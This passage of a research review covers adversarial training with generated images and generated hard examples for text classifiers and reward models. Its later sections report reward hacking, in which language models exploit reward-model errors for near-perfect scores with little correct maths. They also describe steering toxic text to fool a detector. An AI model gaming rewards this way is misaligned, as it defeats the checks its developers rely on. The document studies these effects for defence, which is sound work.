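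The added step also has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, which can misdirect a gradient-based attack. RobustBench lists a stronger attack that uses a smooth approximation of the step when computing gradients. This attack cut robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the original network. Amini and colleagues also applied the method to another network, which had scored 71.07% without it. With the method, that network scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the stronger attack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invited such tailored attacks so that defences would not adapt to AutoAttack alone.

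In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues were still first on the RobustBench leaderboard. In their October review, *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also call Bartoldson's result the current best. RobustBench may be missing newer work, since its most recent model dates from 2024.

### Using the diffusion model's features as well

In February 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* added a diffusion model's internal features to adversarial training, alongside its generated images. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, the frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the original. An extra loss term is lower when the classifier's features match the diffusion model's, after a small network maps one set to the other. The diffusion model isn't needed once training ends, so the classifier runs no slower.

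With 20 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% and clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. For a vision transformer trained with 50 million images, robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. These gains are small but consistent across networks and datasets. They also seem to depend on using features from a network that learned to generate images. Robust accuracy was 64.1% with diffusion features, 62.6% with features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, and 63.4% with neither set of features.

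In the same experiments, generated images helped on ImageNet, where the attack's bound was 4. Adding four million of them raised the robust accuracy of one network, ConvNeXt-B, from 49.4% to 54.3% and its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. Adding the diffusion features as well raised robust accuracy to 56.4% and clean accuracy to 76.3%.

### Certified accuracy

AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the bound. Gains in certified accuracy are good evidence that generated images help, because they can't result from a weak attack.

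Sehwag and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.6 points with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues review another approach, in which the design of the network limits how fast its class scores can change. If the whole list of scores can change by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance, no attack can change the answer within a radius of

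$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest scores. With K = 1, a lead of 0.7 guarantees the answer within a distance of about 0.5.

Brau and colleagues report gains of up to eight points from adding generated images to the training of such networks. They also cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

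### More data without an attacker

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, to see whether enough data can make a classifier robust without attacks during training. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was against a version of DINOv2 that learned from a carefully selected dataset, and models with about 155 times as much data did no better.

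These attacks covered images with geometric patterns, changed their style or corrupted them, without using the model's gradients. The results are therefore closer to out-of-distribution accuracy than to robust accuracy as defined here. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against small worst-case changes. For example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Generated images help robustness so much because the training program also attacks them.

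Even then, the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks then handled new shapes but not new colours.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison in July for 186 models listed on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

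| Dataset and attack bound | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is approximate, because Bunzel found published figures for the exact design in only about half the cases. With exact matches alone, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The averages also include many older models. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel bound, the ten most robust models are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

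Generated images account for part of that improvement. WRN-70-16 had 85.3% clean accuracy after adversarial training without extra data, and 93.3% with Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images. Bunzel compares these figures with the 95.3% accuracy of a similar network trained in the ordinary way. By that estimate, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training fell from ten points to two. But the ordinary network was trained without generated images, and might have done better with them. The gap is still large on harder datasets. The ten most robust models are 13 points behind the best ordinary model on ImageNet and 21 points behind on CIFAR-100.

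## Why hard examples can lower robustness

The most robust classifiers train on ordinary generated images, which an adversarial attack makes harder during training. One reason to generate harder images instead is that hard examples often raise clean accuracy. For example, *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports gains of up to 2.8% from making synthetic versions of only the 30% to 40% of training images that a network doesn't learn early on. This worked better than doing so for the whole dataset.

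Hard examples can lower robustness in adversarial training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They removed a fifth of the images and measured accuracy with and without a strong attack at ε = 8.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
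|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy, even though robust accuracy usually requires more data than clean accuracy does. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Robust accuracy began to fall again when more than about 20% of the images were removed, and the gain was smaller against weaker attacks.

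### An attack makes hard examples harder still

Lee and colleagues explain part of this with a linear classifier. Suppose an example lies at distance d from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of

$$\sigma(-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is this probability, σ(−d), times the length of the input. If all inputs are about equally long, σ(−d) therefore measures how strongly an example affects the weights during training. An attack that moves the example towards the boundary by ε increases this effect to σ(−(d − ε)).

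Take a hard example at distance d₁ and an easy one at a larger distance d₂. The theorem states that an attack widens the gap between their pulls whenever ε is less than the average of the two distances:

$$\sigma(-d_1) - \sigma(-d_2) \;<\; \sigma(-(d_1-\varepsilon)) - \sigma(-(d_2-\varepsilon))$$

At distances of 0.5 and 4, the pulls are 0.378 and 0.018. An attack with ε = 1 raises them to 0.622 and 0.047. The gap between them grows from 0.36 to 0.58 because the probability changes fastest near the boundary and hardly at all far from it.

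The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. As ε increased, the network's average error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose a lot, while its error on the easiest ones barely changed. Whether a strong pull on the weights is harmful depends on what the network learns from the hard images.

### Memorised labels

Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training fits hard images by memorising their labels. When the learning rate drops partway through training, the network starts to classify the hardest training images correctly under attack, while its accuracy on the easy ones stays the same. At the same moment, its robust accuracy on test images starts to fall, a decline known as robust overfitting. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly found that training on only the higher-quality half of the data produced almost no robust overfitting.

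In a more direct test, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images got up to 100% of them right under attack, while a network trained without them got about 0% right. Some of this difference arises because Lee and colleagues chose images that networks tend to get wrong. The results of training on only 10,000 images are more convincing.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
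|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training but nearly worthless for adversarial training, where robust accuracy ended up below the 10% expected from guessing.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, measured memorisation directly. They scored each image by the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when that image is left out of training. About 40% of the images in CIFAR-100 score above 0.15. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on test images resembling these high-scoring images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%. Xu and colleagues connect this to Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness needs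 more data. If only one or two training images show a certain kind of plate, the network is in effect learning that kind from a tiny dataset.

The memorised images also made the network worse at typical ones. Without any high-scoring images in the training set, clean accuracy on typical test images was 92% and robust accuracy was 52%. Adding all of them lowered these figures to 85% and 44%. The added images did not cause this harm in ordinary training.

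Lee and colleagues also try to prove that hard examples lower robustness, but their experiments are much better evidence than the proof. In their model, hard examples lack the robust feature that normal examples have. They have only weak features, which an attack can reverse, and a "memorisation feature", which withstands attacks on training data but not on new data. Adversarial training ignores the weak features and puts more weight on the memorisation feature as the number of hard examples grows. However, the memorisation feature is always zero for normal test examples, so the extra weight affects them only by shrinking the useful weight relative to a fixed bias term. The two classes in the model mirror each other, so the best bias is zero, and with that bias the number of hard examples has no effect on normal ones.

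### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled images

An image can be hard because it is rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, and each case needs a different remedy. A rare image is clear and correctly labelled, but the training set has few others like it, so adding more should help. An ambiguous image has features of two classes, and adding more like it may only blur the boundary between them. A mislabelled image should be relabelled or removed.

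The difficulty ranking used by Lee and colleagues mixes all three, and so does the memorisation score. But most of the hardest CIFAR-10 images can't be mislabelled, because a network trained on them in the ordinary way reached 77.6% accuracy. A test with random labels points the same way. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 82.3%, so their original labels must have contained useful information. Robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 46.1% to 45.7%, while removing the images raised it to 48.8%. For robustness, then, the correct labels of these images were worth little more than random ones. (These figures come from the end of training, after robust overfitting, so they are lower than those in the first table.)

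Xu and colleagues blame ambiguous images for the harm to typical ones. In their example, a network that memorises a plate that looks very much like an apple may classify apples as plates. As evidence, they report that a measure of distance between the classes' internal features fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the high-scoring images. However, the formula they give is for cosine similarity, and a fall in cosine similarity would mean that the classes moved further apart. Either the formula is a misprint or this evidence contradicts their explanation.

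*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower group of images, which the network classifies correctly but which are so close to the decision boundary that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength can change the network's prediction. Some earlier methods give these images more weight in adversarial training, while others give them less weight or use weaker attacks on them. On CIFAR-10, the choice hardly affected robustness. Attacking these images at a tenth of the usual strength, or not at all, left robust accuracy about the same, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images reduced robustness considerably.

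This suggests that being near the boundary is not what makes an image harmful. The images that Lee and colleagues removed were mostly ones the network kept misclassifying and could fit only by memorising them. Wang and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem by training on misclassified images without attacking them.

### Softer labels for harder images

Removing hard images throws away information that helps clean accuracy, and the best number to remove varies with the dataset and the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but make the training labels of hard ones less certain. Ordinary training asks the network to give the labelled class a probability of 1. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, asks for

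$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

where s is the image's difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5, so the easiest image keeps its full label and an image of middling difficulty gets a target of 0.75. The hardest gets 0.5, with about 0.056 for each of the other nine classes. The network no longer has to become certain of a label that it can only memorise.

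The training program runs ordinary adversarial training for 90 passes through the data and records how often the network gets each image wrong. It uses the softened labels for the last 20 passes. The table compares this method with removing the hardest 10% of images and with softening all labels equally, by about the same amount on average. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
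|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.19 | 51.80 | 62.88 | 27.36 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44 | 52.56 | 62.28 | 28.05 |
| Equal softening | 86.96 | 51.99 | 63.02 | 27.67 |
| Softening by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 | 62.95 | 29.33 |

Softening by difficulty gave the highest robust accuracy on both datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Softening all images equally barely helped, so the gain comes from concentrating the softening on hard images. Across the four datasets tested, the largest loss of clean accuracy at this attack strength was 0.8 points.

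Lee and colleagues also tried the method when training with a million images from a diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 57.26% to 57.81%, a much smaller gain, possibly because the extra images left fewer examples that the network had to memorise. The diffusion model wasn't guided to produce hard images, so the experiment doesn't show whether softer labels would make deliberately hard images safe to use.

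### Steering generated classes apart

If hard images lower robustness, a generator could be guided to make easier ones instead. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) guide a diffusion model to generate images whose classes are easier to tell apart.

Ouyang and colleagues start from Schmidt and colleagues' two-class problem, whose class centres are μ and −μ. A generator adds examples centred on cμ and −cμ, so a larger c puts the classes further apart. The classifier's average over n generated examples is cμ plus noise that shrinks as 1/√n. If the labels are correct, doubling c improves this average as much as quadrupling n. Ouyang and colleagues' theorem allows for labelling mistakes and gives a weaker guarantee, in which the number of generated examples sufficient for a robust error of 0.1% is proportional to 1/c.

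The best direction for separating the classes is μ for clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, it is μ with ε subtracted from every entry, assuming every entry of μ is larger than ε. The subtraction gives less weight to weak features, which an attacker can cancel more easily. In the smaller of two simulations, robust accuracy was 46.1% with c = 0.5, 65.6% with c = 1 and 76.0% with c = 1.5.

Easy examples are better in this theory, whereas in Dohmatob's, described earlier, hard ones are better if data is plentiful. The theories disagree because their classifiers learn differently. The classifier in this theory averages its examples, so it learns most from points far from the boundary, where the signal is large compared with the noise. Dohmatob's classifier minimises squared error, which penalises distant points for being too far on the correct side. One theory concerns robust accuracy and the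 other clean accuracy, but that doesn't explain the disagreement, since a larger c improves both. A neural network with a cross-entropy loss resembles neither classifier, and it learns very little from a point it already classifies with confidence. Neither theory can settle which images are best for adversarial training of a neural network.

In the diffusion model, Ouyang and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's features are close to those of a chosen partner and far from those of the other images in the batch:

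$$\ell(x) = -\log \frac{e^{g(x)\cdot g(x^+)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{g(x)\cdot g(x_k)/\tau}}$$

Here g(x) is the image's features, x⁺ is its partner, the x_k are the other images in the batch (including the partner), and τ is a constant. At each sampling step, the guidance moves the image in a direction that lowers this loss. This basic version also pushes images of the same class apart. Another version focuses on similar-looking images from different classes.

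On CIFAR-10, adding 50,000 ordinary generated images raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.4% to 56.3%. Guidance had a much smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.7 across two samplers and three dataset sizes. With the faster sampler, 200,000 guided images gave 58.2%, compared with 57.8% for the same number of ordinary ones. Judging by how accuracy grew with dataset size, matching the guided result would have taken about 280,000 ordinary images, but the gain is hardly larger than the variation between runs. On traffic signs, guidance raised robust accuracy from 56.0% to 56.3%, which is within the noise.

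### Steering towards the boundary

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, tested the opposite direction. They first train an ordinary classifier on the real images and group its internal features into clusters. An image lies between two clusters if it is about equally far from the nearest centre, at distance d₁, and the second nearest, at distance d₂. They then fine-tune a diffusion model with the loss

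$$L_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[d_2(x) - d_1(x)\right]$$

The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second moves them towards the gaps between clusters. The ordinary classifier labels the generated images, and adversarial training uses them together with the real images.

The table compares this experiment with the one by Ouyang and colleagues. Both used 200,000 generated images, the same type of network, and AutoAttack with a bound of about 8. Accuracies are in percent.

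| Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, ordinary | 84.9 | 57.8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, classes pushed apart | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, ordinary | 85.4 | 54.2 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, partly steered to the boundary | 85.7 | 57.4 |

Ghosh and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points by steering towards the boundary, and Ouyang and colleagues raised it by 0.4 by pushing classes apart. But Ghosh and colleagues started from a much lower baseline, and their steered images did no better than Ouyang and colleagues' ordinary ones. The difference between the two training set-ups is larger than the effect of either kind of guidance, so these results don't show which direction is better.

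In their own set-up, Ghosh and colleagues reached 58.4% robust accuracy with a million ordinary images. With steering, they came within a percentage point of that using a fifth as many images, and total computing time fell from 61.0 hours to 15.7. The main benefit was efficiency, since the steered images didn't raise the best robust accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried guiding the diffusion model towards images on which the classifier had low confidence, similar to the entropy guidance in Deliberate Practice. This gave 55.9%, better than ordinary images but worse than the cluster method. They suggest that selecting for low confidence picks up noisy outliers.

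Robust accuracy also depended on the share of extra images near the boundary. In tests that selected images from a finished set, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when 40% of the extra images were near the boundary and the rest were drawn at random. Ghosh and colleagues used the same mixture for the steered images. With a larger share near the boundary, the network overfitted to that region. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they added fewer extra images, and the best share near the boundary was 60%.

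These gains don't contradict the harm that Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues removed real photographs whose labels a network kept getting wrong. Ghosh and colleagues added new images and labelled each with a classifier's own prediction, so every image was on the correct side of that classifier's boundary, however close to it. A network can learn such labels from the images' features without memorising them. Deliberate Practice takes its labels from the prompts, so the classifier may have to memorise some of them. Its images are therefore riskier to add to adversarial training, unless a classifier relabels them or the training program softens their labels.

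If a photograph is hard because it is the only one of its kind, a generator could supply hundreds more, and the network might then learn to recognise that kind robustly, which it couldn't do if the photograph were simply removed. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this, because they steered the generator towards the gaps between clusters rather than towards rare kinds of image. They also computed the clusters only once, from an ordinary classifier. It is still an open question whether it would help to follow the robust classifier's own weak spots as it trains, as Deliberate Practice does for clean accuracy.

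## Language models that write hard examples for text classifiers and reward models

Adversarial training on images gives each altered image the label of the original, which is safe because the change is small. Text has no equally safe kind of small change, so anyone who generates hard text needs another way to get the labels right. Researchers have relied on the prompt, attacks written by people, a second model, and programs that check the answer.

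### Why small edits don't protect the label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that matches no token, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and can use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), swaps chosen this way tend to produce nonsense, while swaps proposed by a language model that fills in blanks produce much more readable text and still fool the models under attack.

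A bigger problem is that an edit can change the correct label. Even a one-token edit, the smallest possible, can reverse a text's meaning, as deleting "not" from "the treatment did not help" does. But a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. Any limit on the number of edits therefore allows some changes that alter the label and rules out some that preserve it.

Limiting how much a classifier's features can change has a similar weakness. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses such a limit because it takes less compute than rewriting documents, but notes that texts with the same meaning don't necessarily have similar features.

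Even replacing words with synonyms often changes the correct label, as Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) found in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They studied natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Of the 100 examples they checked from TextFooler, a popular attack that swaps important words for similar ones, only 51 still had the right label.

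### ToxiGen: a classifier steers the wording

Detectors of toxic language often flag harmless sentences that mention a minority group, because such mentions are common in abusive posts. They also miss insults that contain no swearwords. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write both kinds of example for *TOXIGEN*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless.

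The prompt determines the label. GPT-3 received a list of harmless statements about a group when it was supposed to write another harmless one, and a list of toxic statements when it was supposed to write a toxic one. For 14,174 of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues also steered the wording so that it would fool a classifier. At each step, their program scores every candidate for the next token by

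$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{clf}}(c \mid w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term is GPT-3's log-probability for the token w_{i+1}, given the text so far. In the second term, p_clf is the probability the classifier assigns to class c after the new token is added. The target classifier was HateBERT, a detector of abusive language, and both weights were 0.5.

The class c is always the wrong one for the text the prompt is meant to produce. To get false negatives, which are toxic statements that the classifier labels harmless, Hartvigsen and colleagues combined toxic prompts with c = harmless. To get false positives, they combined harmless prompts with c = toxic. AdvDiff does the same with images, combining conditioning on the true class with guidance toward a wrong one.

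Suppose that, after a toxic prompt, GPT-3 gives one possible next word a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. HateBERT rates the text as 10% likely to be harmless with the first word and 60% likely with the second. If the two models have equal weight, the program ranks the words by the product of these probabilities, 0.04 and 0.06, so the second word ranks higher. The program keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step. It considers only GPT-3's 100 most probable tokens, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the full list.

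### Did the sentences keep their labels?

Hartvigsen and colleagues generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with steering and one without, and had people rate how toxic the statements were. The table shows how often the rating agreed with the prompt.

| Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |

Steered statements fooled HateBERT more often than unsteered ones, 26.4% of the time compared with 16.8%. But most of those written after a toxic prompt were no longer clearly toxic, because the steering often produced sentences that really were harmless. Their average toxicity fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hartvigsen and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to detoxify a language model's output. As training data, though, more than half the statements in this group had "toxic" labels that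 were wrong or doubtful.

The abstract's figure of 94.5% doesn't contradict this, because it is the share of statements rated as toxic that people also considered hate speech, not how often toxic prompts produced toxic statements. Toxicity is also partly a matter of opinion. In a separate set of 792 statements, all three raters agreed on only 55%.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then used the prompts' labels to retrain HateBERT and a second detector, based on the language model RoBERTa. The table gives AUC scores, where random guessing would get 0.5. The human-written column shows the average score across three existing datasets.

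| Training data added | HateBERT, human-written | HateBERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, human-written | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Steered | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Unsteered | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Training on generated statements clearly helped, even though some had wrong labels, but there is much less evidence that the steering helped. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of steered and unsteered statements. On human-written text, training on steered statements gave slightly better results for one detector and slightly worse results for the other. On ToxiGen's own test statements, it gave better results. Training on both kinds worked best, but doubled the amount of data.

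### Imitating human attackers

People trying to evade a deployed detector don't limit themselves to swapping a few words, so Sinha and colleagues trained generators to imitate human attacks. They used the ANLI benchmark, which contains three rounds of attacks on inference classifiers. In each round, people wrote hypotheses that the current classifier misclassified, and the developers then trained a stronger classifier for the next round.

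Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large, the classifier that people had attacked in round one, on the 16,900 attacks from that round plus generated attacks. They tested it on attacks from rounds two and three, which neither the classifier nor the generator had seen. The generator was T5, a language model about as good at the task as BERT-Large, so the classifier's improvement couldn't have come from a more capable model's knowledge.

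They built two generators. The first, direct imitation, trains T5 to write a human attacker's hypothesis when given the premise and label. The second, imitation with controlled exploration, adds a small classifier that reads T5's internal activations. Before choosing each token, the program adjusts T5 for ten gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in the correct label while keeping the text close to the human attack. The classifier's signal therefore helps preserve the label, unlike in ToxiGen, where it works against the label. This method mostly recombines phrases. For example, it combined an attack about the population of Nassau County with a sentence about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016".

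The table shows accuracy in percent. BERT-Attack is another word-substitution attack, and CT-GAN is a GAN for text. The two rows marked "ordinary examples" use the same generators, trained on standard inference data instead of human attacks.

| Added to the round-one attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
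| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation, ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Controlled exploration, ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation, human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Controlled exploration, human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Generated attacks that imitated human ones raised accuracy from 32.5% to as high as 43.4% on round two and from 29.4% to as high as 40.2% on round three, though these two best results come from different generators. Every other kind of generated attack lowered accuracy on round one, and all but one lowered it on round two. On round three, these other kinds made little difference or helped slightly, so the abstract's statement that they "degrade robustness" is too broad.

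These accuracies are low for a task with three answers, where guessing gets about 33%. The starting classifier did worse than guessing on both later rounds, as expected on examples written to exploit the tendencies of similar classifiers. Some of the gain may come from unlearning those tendencies, but that could account for only about four of the eleven points on round three.

On a hate-speech benchmark with a similar design, the gains on later attacks were much smaller. Controlled exploration raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 in one round and from 0.77 to 0.79 in the next. Both gains were about the size of the standard error over three runs. Direct imitation slightly lowered the AUC in both rounds.

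### Measures that didn't predict usefulness

Researchers often judge an attack by how many of its examples have the right label, how often it fools the classifier, or how closely its examples resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues compared three generators on the first two measures. The success rates show how often each generator fooled the classifier trained on round one, counting only examples with the right label.

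| Generator | Right label | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% |
| Controlled exploration | 78% | 88% |

TextFooler beat direct imitation on both measures, and its examples were also more similar to the round-two attacks. But training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on round two by nearly five points, while training on direct imitation's examples raised it by nearly seven. The human attacks from rounds two and three fooled the classifier only 67% and 71% of the time.

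Oddly, direct imitation helped even though only 39% of its labels were correct, barely better than chance. Sinha and colleagues call the findings surprising and don't explain them. They compared three generators and checked 100 examples from each, which is enough to show that none of these measures is a reliable guide, but not that label validity is unimportant. The generator with the most correct labels also had the best results on two of the three rounds.

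The method needs a fair number of human attacks to learn from. With 100, direct imitation didn't help on later rounds. With about 1,000, accuracy reached 36.5% on round two and 36.1% on round three. However, accuracy on ordinary inference data fell. Nobody attacked the improved classifiers directly, so the results don't show how well they would resist attacks from people who had adapted to them.

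### Reward models face an attacker by design

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For scores r₊ and r₋, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_+ - r_-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. They then train the language model to get high scores. This training amounts to an attack, since the language model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes language models that learned to get nearly perfect scores from a reward model while getting the mathematics right less than 4% of the time.

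Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for such mistakes with a method much like ToxiGen's. To find good answers with low scores, they start from a language model that normally gives good answers. At each step they take its most probable next tokens and choose the one that minimises

$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}, w) - \alpha \log \pi(w)$$

where r is the reward model's score with token w added and π is the language model's probability for w. (The paper has a plus sign here, which would favour improbable tokens and is probably a misprint.) To find bad answers with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and maximise the score instead. They keep a new answer only if it puts the pair in the wrong order, then retrain the reward model with the order corrected. The labels depend on each language model staying good or bad while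 the reward pulls it the other way, which is what often failed with ToxiGen's toxic prompts.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get the label from a second reward model. They train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximise

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y)$$

provided that R₁, the reward model under attack, scores the answer above a threshold. R₂ is a separate reward model and λ is about 10, so a low score from R₂ counts heavily. If R₁ likes an answer and R₂ strongly dislikes it, Bukharin and colleagues treat it as bad and pair it with an ordinary answer as the better one.

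People mostly agreed with these labels, judging the attacking answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs for three leading reward models. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

About 1,000 of these examples gave the best results, and adding more gave worse results. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this is because the examples are too similar to one another. With the retrained reward model, a language model could train for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse.

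The attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, whereas the GAN that Dunn and colleagues retuned against an image classifier was still finding mistakes after 30. The attack's own limits may explain this as much as the retraining does. The search finds only answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses any mistake they share.

### APRM: corrupting correct steps

For long mathematical solutions, a process reward model judges each step instead of the whole answer. It needs examples of wrong steps, which are expensive to label by hand. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, generate them by training a language model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model accepts. They call the method APRM. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and learn by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

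| Step after rewriting | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

A generator that only maximises a classifier's loss can produce examples with the wrong label. The methods in the bottom two rows address this problem. The generator loses a point whenever it fails to make the step wrong, regardless of the reward model's output.

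One problem in the paper concerns a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. What is the chance of a 2 on the second roll? After 500 training steps, the generator simply miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found that the chance is 1/3 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took the plain average, 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely, so the answer is

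$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

All the arithmetic in the generator's version is right, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

### Who decides that a step is wrong?

The rewards depend on whether the rewritten step is wrong, which a program decides using the original step as a reference. The program first checks that the new step is similar to the original without being a copy. For example, the new step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and a standard measure of the edit distance between them must be at most 0.35. The program then looks for errors by comparing the two steps' formulas and numbers, and by checking for division by zero, inconsistent units and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold.

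Such a program can mark a correct step as wrong because it is different. It compares formulas by subtracting one from the other and simplifying, so it could treat x = 3 as contradicting 2x = 6. If the reward model accepts such a step, the generator gains a point and the reward model loses one, even though the reward model was right. The generator could then learn to exploit the program's mistakes instead of the reward model's.

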